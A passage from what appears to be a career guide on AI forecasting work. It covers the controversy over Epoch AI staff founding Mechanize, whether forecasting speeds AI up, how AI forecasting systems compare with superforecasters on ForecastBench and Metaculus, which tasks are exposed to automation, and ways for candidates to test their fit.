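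Chris Leong made the argument in more detail on the same forum. Forecasting organisations benefit from hiring people who disagree about AI risk, because a team that thinks alike will share the same biases, and from outsiders talking to them freely. Leong argued that both depend on trust that employees will not use what they learn to profit from speeding up AI, and that the founders, by leaving to do so, had made it riskier for the next employer to hire someone with their views. Leong also thought that funders would now value Epoch AI less and that it would struggle to raise money.

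One commenter complained that Open Philanthropy had given Epoch AI $9 million, only for three of its people to found the startup. The total was actually about $13 million by the end of March 2025. But that money was for Epoch AI's research, and critics have not shown that the foundation paid for any of Mechanize's. They have a stronger case about experience and reputation. For example, Epoch AI once advertised for an economist who would report to Besiroglu and build models of how AI would automate work. Someone could have taken that job to help governments prepare for automation, then found that their manager was about to start a company to automate work.

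Barnett replied to Leong that he doubted AI would trigger a runaway acceleration by improving its own software. He therefore thought automating software engineering would be valuable mainly because companies spend so much on programmers. Even if such an acceleration did happen, he thought faster progress would be good, because it would bring medical and economic benefits sooner to people alive today without predictably causing long-term harm that outweighed them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu later complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that critics who expect their work to destroy the world have no standard argument that anyone could answer.

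METR measured a doubling of speed at Anthropic in autumn 2026, which makes Barnett's first point harder to defend, though a doubling is far from a runaway process. His second point is mostly about values. A person who gives great weight to future generations will not accept even a small increase in the risk of extinction in exchange for the benefits he describes, but someone who mainly cares about people alive today might.

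Another forum member raised a problem that applies even if the founders are sincere. People who think AI is safe can earn a lot by building it and will lose that income if they change their minds, while those who think it is dangerous have no comparable opportunity. Over time, this could make experts as a group more optimistic than the evidence justifies.

Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026) reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to use Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. Google completed the deal by September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), and Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August. The price suggests that Google could not easily have found the same skills elsewhere, which weakens the excuse that someone else would have done the work anyway.

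Epoch AI's director replied to the critics in *What is Epoch?* that the organisation is "not a company incubator" and that staff naturally move in different directions. Another cofounder, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people. The director is happy to employ people with different beliefs as long as their work serves Epoch AI's mission, and to part ways when it no longer does. If former staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch AI, it may negotiate a fair price.

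One reader of that post questioned Epoch AI's assumption that people who know more about AI will, on average, make better decisions about it. Epoch's own staff were among the best-informed people in the world, and in the reader's opinion several of them had just made a terrible decision. A few people are not enough to disprove a claim about averages, but the episode shows that people can study the same data and still want opposite things. A forecaster therefore needs to think about who will use a forecast as well as whether it is accurate.

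Leong's prediction about money was wrong, at least for Epoch AI's main funder, Coefficient Giving. Its largest grant to Epoch came more than a year after the founders left.

### Whether to hire for shared values

An employer could try to prevent another Mechanize by hiring only people who share its concern about AI risk. Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Leong, thought this would ruin the forecasts, because an organisation that hires only people who expect AGI soon and think it dangerous will publish the views it selected for. Bouchard found it refreshing that one of Mechanize's founders expected AGI to take another 30 to 40 years. Bouchard thought Epoch AI had to either accept that some staff would found such companies or have biased forecasts.

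Leong denied proposing a test of people's timelines. David Mathers, another member of the forum, pointed out that beliefs about dates and beliefs about danger are separate. An employer could hire people who expect AGI late but think it will be very dangerous. It could also hire people like Mathers, who thinks the risk of extinction is low but considers even a one-in-a-thousand chance a good reason not to speed up AI. Mathers agreed that there was a real tension, and said it was reasonable to worry about echo chambers and about projects that begin as safety work and end up making AI more capable.

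This would leave plenty of room for disagreement about dates, but less about risk. An organisation that forecasts only computing power might not lose much. One that estimates the chance of catastrophe would lose more, because it would have excluded the people most likely to say its estimate was too high.

Another commenter suggested looking at people's motives instead of their opinions. Someone strongly attracted to money may be more likely to leave for a startup than someone who has long timelines. Motives are hard to judge in an interview, though, and the offer that changes a person's mind may arrive years later. Written rules about confidential data would be fairer than either test. They would stop former employees from taking private information with them, but not from using the skills they had learned.

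Applicants with unusual views can ask an interviewer when a colleague last persuaded the organisation to change its position. Those who are very worried about AI can also ask whether the organisation would object if a colleague left to build AI.

### Whether forecasting speeds AI up

Forecasters' published work could make AI more dangerous even if none of them leaves to found a company. When Epoch AI announced its launch in 2022, a reader asked how it decided what to publish, because getting people excited about building larger models could do harm. *The Economist* had used Epoch AI's work in an article called "The blessings of scale".

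A member of Epoch AI's team replied that the team had held three long discussions about particular publications, none of which led to a substantial change. On at least three other occasions, the team had dropped a project or removed information from an article, partly to avoid drawing attention to a topic. The team member thought AI safety researchers had generally become too secretive. They argued that the large companies already had huge incentives to build bigger models, so an article about the trend was unlikely to persuade them to spend much more, while safety researchers would benefit from knowing what Epoch AI had found.

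Epoch AI now calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for the world. It acknowledges that many of its projects, including FrontierMath and its research on what could limit the growth of AI models, may help AI developers. It takes on such projects if their main purpose is to improve public understanding. Many people worried about AI would choose a stricter position, and they may want to decide whether they can accept this one before they apply.

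Whether a publication speeds AI up probably depends on what developers already know. AI companies know how many chips they own, so they learn little about themselves from Epoch AI's estimates, though they may learn something about their rivals. Ministers and journalists learn a great deal from the same estimates. A more efficient method of training models would be useful to every developer but to few ministers. Anthropic seems to have reasoned along these lines when it removed evidence from METR's assessment in November 2026 on the grounds that the evidence might help competitors.

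Benchmarks are harder to classify. In the debate over *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one critic argued that good, difficult tests are scarcer than training data, and that a company with constant access to one can use it to improve its models. Another participant thought FrontierMath did more good than harm because it showed the public how quickly AI was improving. This person also cared more about how suddenly AI would advance in the final stage than about when that stage would begin, and did not see how a mathematics test would affect that suddenness. Both could agree that Epoch AI would have done less harm by keeping the answers to itself.

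Whether a forecasting report does more good than harm depends partly on how many people use it. By the 2025 count, about 1,100 people work on AI safety. As a rough example, suppose a report brings transformative AI forward by one day, so that they lose 1,100 person-days of preparation. If the report also saves each of them five days of misdirected work, they gain 5,500 person-days, and it is well worth publishing. If only 50 of them use it, they gain 250, which is less than they lose, and it would have been better to keep the report private. The one-day figure is invented, and most trend reports may not speed AI up by even an hour. But a forecaster who can't name many people who would use a report has a weaker case for publishing it.

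Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon could also encourage governments to race to build it. *AI 2027* describes such a race, and some readers may have taken it as advice. But AI companies make such forecasts too. Rosenberg notes that Dario Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027 influences Anthropic's work and its approach to policymakers. If independent forecasters kept quiet, governments would still hear the companies' forecasts but have fewer ways to check them.

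Advising the companies directly is more controversial. A representative of the Swift Centre mentioned its work with leading AI companies. One commenter thought that such work probably did more harm than good and that helping any of these companies, except perhaps Anthropic, supports dangerous acceleration, but considered the opposing view almost as strong. The representative could not discuss the details but compared the work to testing models for dangerous behaviour. Another participant pointed out that many technical safety researchers also work with AI companies, so this objection gives people little reason to prefer technical safety jobs to forecasting.

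Coefficient Giving considered the same risk before it offered money for AI forecasting tools, since grantees might create useful training data or new tests for developers to compete on. The foundation decided that the benefits probably outweighed the harm, because the grants were small compared with what AI companies spend and the tools would make models better calibrated and easier to understand. It also tried to exclude projects that would make AI more autonomous or deceptive. The small size of the grants is a weaker argument than it seems, because it limits the benefits as well as the harm. Choosing projects carefully is a better safeguard, and candidates can do the same by asking who would be most eager to use the results of their work.

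### What to read before accepting a job

1. Who pays, and how much comes from the largest funder? Add up the donations on the employer's funding page, as one can with Epoch AI's *Our funding*. If there is no such page, most American charities have to publish an annual tax return, Form 990. If one funder provides more than half the money, ask when its current grant ends.
2. Does that funder still want this kind of work? Read its latest programme page, not the announcement of the original grant. Coefficient Giving posted the closure of the Forecasting Fund on the fund's own page.
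3. Does the salary come from general support or from a grant for one project? The funder's public list of grants usually gives the purpose of each.
4. Who owns the results? Look for the employer's standard contract. Epoch AI's *Consultation General Terms and Conditions* lets Epoch AI keep ownership of the material it gives to clients, whereas OpenAI owns the FrontierMath problems it commissioned. Ask which arrangement would apply to your project.
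5. Who are the clients, and what can the employer publish? Compare the services it advertises, as in Epoch AI's *Work with our experts*, with the reports on its website. A long list of clients and few reports suggests that most of the work is private.
6. Has the employer kept the promises it made after its last mistake? Read the apology or correction, then check who the acknowledgements in its newest papers thank for funding. For Epoch AI, start with its clarification about FrontierMath.
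7. Where have former staff gone? Compare an archived copy of the staff page with people's current profiles on LinkedIn. Look up your future manager as well, whose name may be in the job advertisement.
8. What would the employer refuse to publish or build? Read its mission statement, such as Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?*, and ask for a recent example of a project it turned down because of the harm it might do.

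## Checking whether AI will take over the work

AI systems now answer short-run forecasting questions about as accurately as the best human forecasters, and far more cheaply. Someone who trains mainly to give well-calibrated answers is preparing for work that AI can already do. People who decide which questions to ask, collect unpublished information or help officials use the answers have better prospects, though AI can do parts of those jobs too.

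### How an AI forecasting system works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program, called a scaffold, that leads them through a long research process. Scott Alexander tried one built by FutureSearch and described the result in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026. Some philanthropists had recently started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, so he asked it how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040.

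The system searches for evidence first. The simplest bots run one search and give the model a summary of the news. More elaborate ones let the model read the results, work out what is missing and search again. Within two minutes, FutureSearch's system had started three subagents (extra copies of the model that each do part of the research) and read 16 websites. It eventually cited 212 sources.

The model then reasons from base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. For this step, Metaculus gives its own bots standard instructions to state how much time is left, what the answer will be if nothing changes, one way the question could resolve as yes, and one way it could resolve as no. Metaculus also tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. For the colds question, FutureSearch's system gave weight to 50 years of failed vaccine research and to the number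 of separate things that would all have to go right.

A model can give a different answer each time it is asked the same question, so most systems make several forecasts, often with models from different companies, and combine them. Many take the median. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater in which a supervising model reconciles forecasts that disagree.

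The last step corrects habitual errors. If a system's past forecasts were too close to 50 percent, its makers can stretch the new ones:

adjusted log-odds = *a* + *b* × original log-odds

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.5, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 78 percent, and a forecast of 50 percent doesn't change. The makers choose *a* and *b* using questions that have already resolved, so the correction helps only while the system keeps making the same kind of error.

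FutureSearch's system took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7 percent. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent, depending on how one read the question. A client who would have been satisfied with the human's answer could have had a similar one for $8, though all three forecasts could be wrong in the same way.

### ForecastBench

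FRI compares AI systems with superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions about future events, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. Half come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty, because the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions.

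In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that models were improving by about 0.016 a year and projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95 percent range from December 2025 to January 2028. A later update, Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the date at November 2026.

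The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, ranked slightly above them on the market questions. Few forecasters had expected this so early. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in the winter the median superforecaster on FRI's panel had predicted AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert had said 2030. Those forecasts now look slow, though they could still prove right, since AI has only matched the superforecasters so far.

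The human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024, when thirty-nine superforecasters made a single set, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has extrapolated from them ever since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do better by working in teams and revising as news comes in. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend superforecasters, but the Good Judgment Project's experiments support the point about teams. A reader of FRI's October announcement complained instead that the comparison favors the humans, because it sets a single AI system against the superforecasters' median, which benefits from averaging.

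A more serious problem is that everyone who answers a market question can see the market's price from ten days earlier. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether forecasters did better than that price. Of 527 entries, 442 were clearly less accurate than the price they had seen. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed real signs of beating it, and neither result is significant after correcting for 527 tests. On a scale where always answering "50 percent" earns 50, FRI's own simple test models scored 51.5 without the price. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it.

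Those test models can't search the web, so specialised systems would presumably do much better than they do when no market price is given. Still, the questions officials most want answered usually have no market, and ForecastBench is a poor guide to how well AI would answer them.

### Metaculus's contests

Each season, Metaculus pays ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, to answer some of the same questions as the bots. It hides their answers so that the bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of these. Metaculus used the other questions to pick the ten best bots, so that a bot couldn't make the team through lucky guesses on the shared questions. It then combined the forecasts within each team and compared the two teams.

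The score depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero is a tie, and on a yes-or-no question, a bot score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 82 percent as much probability as the professionals did.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
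| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In May 2026, the professionals were still well ahead in Metaculus's separate ranking of ordinary models, which don't use elaborate scaffolds. The spring contest results came out in September and the summer results on 1 December. Wilson gives a *p*-value of 0.935 for the professionals' lead in the summer results, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. So the bots could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than the professionals, but a gap like the one in 2025 is very unlikely.

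The best individual professionals did a little better against the bots than the team scores suggest. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12, so a typical bot is still much worse than a professional. But a buyer would choose a good bot, and good bots are not especially hard to build. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots.

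ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion. Anyone who plans to earn a living by forecasting more accurately than AI on questions that resolve within a few months should expect to lose that advantage soon, if they still have it.

### Questions that are harder for machines

AI systems have had more trouble with conditional forecasts, such as how likely a cyberattack would be if AI companies adopted a particular safeguard. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when FRI tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters and expected them to improve gradually.

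Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a policy would cause. For example, if companies adopt the safeguard only when they already expect attacks, attacks will be more common where it is in use, even if it works. An AI system can try to allow for this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances, which would take people far too long, but nobody has shown how well that works. FRI is testing this approach with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

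AI progress is another weak spot. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September. This leaves room for better forecasters of AI progress, but they won't necessarily be human. People made the same mistake as the bots, and a bot that learns to correct for it could do so on thousands of questions at once.

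### Which tasks are exposed

Answering forecasting questions is the work most exposed to AI. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that they were close, and that AI could do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Clients are starting to see AI and human forecasts side by side. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts and reasoning from three AI companies next to those of its expert panel.

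Financial questions may be the easiest for machines. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) found that Samaya's AI system predicted company earnings more accurately than analysts 40 times out of 50. Companies tend to report slightly higher earnings than analysts expect, so a program that just guessed higher than the analysts would also have won more than half the time, though probably not as often as Samaya's system.

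For now, people whose work is choosing the questions are better protected from automation. AI models did poorly when Dai and colleagues tested them on finding informative questions and when METR asked them to design evaluations. But Good Judgment already uses AI to help generate questions, and Rosenberg expects AI to make it easier to find questions that would settle a disagreement, since it can make huge numbers of conditional forecasts, a task people find tedious. Finding out what a client is really deciding is the part of this work most likely to last, because clients rarely write that down and sometimes don't know until someone asks.

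Data collection is less safe from automation than it sounds. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, has built a website where AI does analysis that used to take a lot of staff time, such as tracking whether Federal Reserve officials favour higher interest rates. Irwin (2026) reports in *AI economic research is getting really good* that AI can now do much of economists' work. Preseen's system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from PDF files. An agent that can do this can probably also estimate a data centre's chip count from a planning document, as trend researchers do now.

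Information that nobody has recorded is much harder for an AI agent to get. Someone has to time professionals at long tasks, as METR did, persuade a company to share its internal figures, or interview an engineer who will speak only in confidence. A researcher who gathers data this way has more to offer than one who is quick at analysing public datasets.

Access to decision-makers may last longer still, but it supports few jobs. *人工智慧加速經濟學研究* (林, 2026) covers an interview in which Furman said that if he were back at the White House, he would choose an AI system over 20 human analysts. He would still need people for meetings, the press and Congress. If other offices make the same choice, they will keep the advisers who attend meetings but not most of the analysts. Rosenberg also expects officials to upload confidential documents and question an AI forecaster directly, in which case they may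 not need a go-between.

AI could threaten the job of vouching for forecasts, because it can build a track record much faster than a person can. If a forecaster gives 50 unrelated events a 70 percent chance, the share that happen measures the forecaster's calibration only to within about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 events, the margin is about 3 points. Alexander thinks the public might also trust a well-known AI brand more readily than "superforecasters", whom most people have never heard of.

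But no system has a track record on strange or distant events. When Alexander asked about a treaty between the US and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres, FutureSearch's system gave it a 1 percent chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2 percent. People close to him were putting a lot of money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that the question was too unlike the ones the systems had been tested on, and admitted that it looked bad to reject their advice the first time it challenged his views. Someone who understands both the subject and the systems could judge more fairly whether a question is too unusual for them, and funders may well pay for that.

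| Kind of work | Most exposed tasks | Tasks likely to last longer |
|---|---|---|
| Trend and data research | Searching documents, routine analysis, charts | Getting unpublished figures, noticing that a source is wrong |
| Expert panels and question platforms | Making forecasts, summarising people's reasoning | Recruiting experts, deciding which disagreements matter |
| Scenarios and models | Coding a model, testing its inputs | Choosing assumptions that no data can settle |
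| Capability measurement | Running tests, writing routine software | Designing realistic tasks, timing people, investigating cheating |
| Applied forecasting | Quick estimates, background briefings | Learning what the client is deciding, delivering bad news |
| Engineering, design, communications and operations | Routine code, short summaries | Security, hiring, managing people |

### Whether cheaper forecasts mean fewer forecasters

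Rosenberg thinks AI may soon make high-quality forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. A policy researcher could then get an answer to their exact question, with an explanation. De Neufville thinks this would fix a basic problem with the old method, which is that an official can't do much with a single probability. Officials also need to know why something is likely, what would change that and how the alternatives compare, and asking people all of that has usually been too slow and expensive.

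The field could therefore become much more useful while employing fewer people. How many people it needs depends on how much of the work AI speeds up and how many more forecasts clients order. Suppose ten analysts at a consultancy spend 80 percent of their time researching and making forecasts, and AI makes that part ten times faster. Each analyst can then finish about 3.6 times as many projects (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08)). The consultancy would need about six analysts if clients ordered twice as many projects as before, and about eleven if they ordered four times as many.

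Now suppose the analysts spend only 20 percent of their time on forecasts, and the rest on interviewing clients and choosing questions. The same AI then lets each analyst finish 1.2 times as many projects. If orders double, the consultancy has to hire six more people. So an applicant should ask both whether demand is growing and how the staff spend their week.

In his interview with Qureshi, Benjamin Todd gives two examples of occupations that grew despite automation. AI is good at reading medical images, but radiologists spend only about a third of their time on that, and their employment has risen. Cash machines roughly halved the staff a bank branch needed. Branches became cheaper to open, so banks opened more, and the total number of tellers rose for 20 years, until customers could bank on their phones. Employment of forecasters might also rise and then fall, but the rise probably won't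 last 20 years, because AI is improving faster than cash machines did.

Some employers have a backlog of work. Todd says METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff to start one or two a quarter. Even at two a quarter, the last would start nearly four years from now. If AI lets METR's staff work faster, they can clear the backlog sooner, so METR would have little reason to cut jobs.

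Much of the demand for other kinds of forecasting is less certain. Cultivate Labs lost clients because managers ignored the forecasts, and making the forecasts a hundred times cheaper would not have kept those clients.

### A student and a mid-career specialist

Todd plans for three scenarios: AGI arrives by 2029, progress levels off for decades, or the pace falls somewhere in between. Which one to plan for depends partly on a person's career stage.

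A hypothetical student can take a junior job now and do one unit of good a year, or study for two more years and then do two units a year. If AI takes over the work at the end of 2029, the job is worth 3 units and further study is worth 2. If the work lasts ten years, the job is worth 10 and further study is worth 16. Further study is the better choice unless the student is more than 86 percent sure that AI will take over at the end of 2029.

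That changes if work done just before an early AGI matters more. If it matters ten times as much, the student should take the job when the fast scenario is more than 38 percent likely. Todd reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance of AI doing AI research on its own by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. A student who shares that view and thinks the next three years are exceptionally important has a good reason to start now. Other students can reasonably finish their degrees.

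In the slower scenarios, forecasts will cost almost nothing for most of the student's career, so what they study matters as well as when they start. Todd expects the most valuable skills to be those that are hard to automate, such as managing people and making judgments in messy situations, and those that make AI more useful, such as checking its work. He doesn't think a student who could do well in an office job should retrain as a plumber, because the pay gap is still large. Furman tells economics students to develop something distinctive, since rearranging or interpreting existing data no longer sets anyone apart. A student interested in AI forecasting might learn to run surveys and experiments, or get to know one part of the AI industry very well. They could treat forecasting practice as a way to improve their judgment.

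A mid-career specialist has less to gain from studying because they already have more knowledge to use. Todd thinks people can move into work on AI risk within a few months, even without a technical background. An engineer with 15 years in electricity supply could tell Epoch AI which power projects are likely to be late. In the fast scenario, that knowledge is useful immediately, and a two-year degree would use up most of the time left. If progress levels off, the engineer will have given up seniority for a job that AI may partly take over anyway, so a secondment or part-time consulting would be a safer start.

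The choice is different for a specialist who already makes important decisions, such as a government official. Cheap AI forecasts make another forecaster less valuable, but they don't give anyone else the official's authority or contacts. Before a funding round, the official could buy 50 forecasts at $8 each, or $400 in total, and may do more good by staying in government to act on them than by leaving to produce forecasts.

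## Testing your fit and getting hired

Someone who still finds the career attractive can test it before giving up anything important, starting with the cheapest test:

1. Forecast about 60 AI questions in public over three months, for three or four hours a week.
2. Spend about 100 hours over the next few months on one piece of original research about an AI trend, and publish it.
3. Do a fellowship or a short contract.
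4. Apply for permanent jobs.

The first two steps take roughly 150 hours and fit around a job or a degree. The later steps take longer but give better evidence, because they are closer to the work that employers pay for. Not everyone needs all four. An engineer who already knows how data centres get their electricity, for example, could start with the research.

### What older advice gets right

80,000 Hours suggests that people who want to bring forecasting into institutions judge their fit by asking whether they could get a job in a relevant part of government and whether they know how to influence decisions in a bureaucracy. It suggests that would-be researchers ask whether they could get into a relevant PhD programme at a top-30 university, whether they have ideas for things to study, and whether they could work alone for many days at a time and stick with a project for years.

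The questions about temperament and bureaucracy are still useful. The question about a PhD is less relevant now, at least for people who want to study AI trends. When 80,000 Hours described research jobs, it mainly had in mind behavioural science labs like Philip Tetlock's, which would very likely require a PhD, but Epoch AI invites people to apply regardless of credentials. Someone who starts a PhD in 2027 may also finish it after AI has taken over much of the work.

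Holden Karnofsky's advice from 2023 was easier to follow. He suggested learning about forecasting, starting with Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, and building a record on public forecasting sites, which people can do part-time. At the time, the best human forecasters were well ahead of AI. By July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, even a few top superforecasters were no longer confident that they could beat the bots. A good record is therefore now a weaker selling point, but building one is still an easy way for people to find out how overconfident they are and whether they enjoy the work. Karnofsky's warning against rushing into an AI job that is a mediocre fit still applies.

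In his interview with Qureshi, Benjamin Todd suggests asking people at an organisation what you should do in the next three months to become the best candidate for a particular role. Their answers will probably be more up to date than any career guide.

### Two forecasters and five questions

A beginner should choose questions whose answers could change somebody's plans. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) observes that AI forecasting has mostly aimed at a general understanding of the field instead. One of the first questions in Metaculus's AI tournament, for example, was how many papers on language processing would appear on a preprint site.

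Suppose two people, Nadia and Owen, forecast the same five questions about the first half of 2027. The table gives each person's probability for each question and its squared error. The average of a person's squared errors is their Brier score, and lower is better.

| Event | Did it happen? | Nadia | Nadia's error | Owen | Owen's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model sets a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
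| Congress passes a law requiring licences for advanced AI | No | 10% | 0.01 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| METR reports a time horizon above 100 hours | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| A model with downloadable weights becomes the best in the world | No | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| A leading company delays a model after a failed safety test | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 5% | 0.9025 |
| Brier score | | | 0.118 | | 0.186 |

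Owen was closer on four of the five questions but got the worse score, because he had almost ruled out the delay. If the company had released its model on time, Nadia would have scored 0.078 and Owen 0.0055. So one company's decision determined which of them looked like the better forecaster.

Nadia deserves some credit for taking the possibility of a delay seriously. But events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 5 percent likely should happen one time in twenty, and five questions are too few to show whether the events Owen calls 5 percent likely happen more often.

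### How long a record has to be

Suppose Nadia really is the better forecaster, by 0.02 on average, and that the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 from question to question. After *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15 ÷ √*n*. For a difference of 0.02 to be twice its standard error, they need:

*n* = (2 × 0.15 ÷ 0.02)² = 225 questions

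Even with 225 questions, Nadia would have only about a 50 percent chance of a lead that large, because luck will push her measured lead below 0.02 about half the time. She would need about 450 questions for an 80 percent chance.

Those figures hold only if each question is a separate test, but AI questions tend to resolve together. One strong new model could settle ten of them in a week. If the questions come in groups of ten, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 3.7 (1 + 9 × 0.3), from 225 to about 830. At 20 questions a month, that would take Nadia and Owen about three and a half years.

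Large differences show up sooner, since with 60 fairly independent questions a difference of about 0.04 is twice its standard error. A three-month record can therefore show that someone is much worse than the other people on a site, but it can't distinguish a good forecaster from an excellent one. A season of the Metaculus Cup can't reliably do so either, because the contest has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten.

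Beginners can learn about their calibration more quickly. If someone gives each of 20 unrelated events an 80 percent chance and only 12 happen, they are probably overconfident and can start making less extreme forecasts straight away.

### Why more practice may not help much

After a promising first three months, spending another year on the forecasting sites may help much less. Eli Lifland, who once did something similar, guesses that large amounts of practice bring steeply diminishing returns.

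AI Impacts used evidence from the Good Judgment Project to rank 15 things associated with accurate forecasts, and Longterm Wiki reproduces the list. Past performance in the same broad subject comes first, followed by making more predictions on the same question and taking more time to think. A one-hour training module is seventh, and practice is last. The ranking reflects confidence in the evidence as well as the size of each effect, so practice may matter more than its position suggests. Even so, an hour of training is a better way to start than a hundred hours of unguided forecasting.

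Lifland guesses that 30 to 60 percent of AI safety staff could become superforecasters, which also makes the title look less exclusive. The guess may be too high, because the original superforecasters had beaten many capable people. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, 57 percent of the project's volunteers had postgraduate training. Still, if even half as many staff could do it as Lifland guesses, an AI safety organisation could get accurate forecasts from its existing staff, so an outsider with a good forecasting record would have to offer something else as well.

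It therefore makes sense to move on to research after about 60 questions, while still forecasting for perhaps an hour a week.

### When a record helps and when research does more

A forecasting record matters most in jobs that consist of forecasting, which are mostly short contracts. Weekday AI's *Superforecaster (AI Research Project)* (2025) offered $140 to $245 an hour, for 10 to 20 hours a week, to people who had been accurate over several years and preferably belonged to a group such as the Good Judgment Project. A similar advertisement offered $105 to $140 an hour to people who ranked highly on sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The pay is excellent, but the first job was to help make AI systems better at forecasting, so the people hired would have been improving systems that compete with them for work.

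Employers with permanent jobs care more about research than about forecasting experience. For a consultations researcher job in 2025, Epoch AI required research experience but listed forecasting experience only as "nice to have". In its 2026 advertisement for researchers, it asked all applicants for skill at making estimates but mentioned previous forecasting research only as a bonus for one team. Forethought looks for people who have their own views about what is important and a history of "getting obsessed with a project" and doing it well.

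A forecasting record can still get someone noticed. In the 2026 debate about whether to fund forecasting, one participant, a lawyer, said they could never have become involved with Epoch AI without being one of the best forecasters on Metaculus. The lawyer later wrote a report with an Epoch AI researcher about how fast companies could increase robot production. Marcus Abramovitch objected that this was just a forecaster getting forecasting work. The lawyer replied that most of the report was research and data collection, which would mean the work also required skills other than forecasting.

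Other participants named successful people who had once topped the rankings, including a Manifold trader who joined METR and ran its studies of how much AI speeds up programmers. These people may have been talented enough to succeed without the rankings. Someone with no contacts or relevant degree probably gains the most from a forecasting record, because they have few other ways to show their ability.

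### One piece of original research

The research project should be small enough to finish and should produce a number nobody has published. For example, someone could find 30 announcements of AI data centres that gave an opening date and check how many opened on time. If 18 were late, they would estimate that 60 percent of such projects run late, give or take about 18 percentage points (twice the standard error, √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 30)). They could then publish a forecast for next year's openings, which readers can check.

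An AI agent could find most of the announcements in an afternoon. The researcher adds more by finding out what "open" meant in each case, perhaps by phoning the local electricity company. A data centre that switches on a tenth of its chips by the promised date could count as on time or very late, depending on the definition. The researcher also adds more by noticing when a firm has quietly changed its target.

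Before publishing, it is worth asking two people who know the subject what they think is wrong with the draft. Their corrections will improve the work, and if they are impressed they may later act as references. For similar reasons, MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, advises applicants to publish blog posts and share their findings.

### Fellowships and short contracts

Fellows do research for two or three months, usually with an experienced mentor. The fellowships pay a stipend, so people can try the work full-time without living on savings. MATS has the closest link to AI forecasting, because researchers at the AI Futures Project have offered to mentor its fellows. The researchers suggest projects such as writing new branches of the *AI 2027* scenario and improving the group's tabletop exercise. They want people who reason and write well, learn quickly and can do research on their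 own, but they don't ask for a forecasting record.

Most of the alternatives cover AI policy or safety more broadly, so a would-be forecaster should look for a suitable mentor before applying. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* is for people who want jobs that mainly involve producing or using research. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* teaches practical policy skills to professionals from varied backgrounds. ERA runs a programme in Cambridge with tracks in governance and technical safety, and Pivotal runs a shorter one in London.

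| Programme | Length and dates | Pay | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
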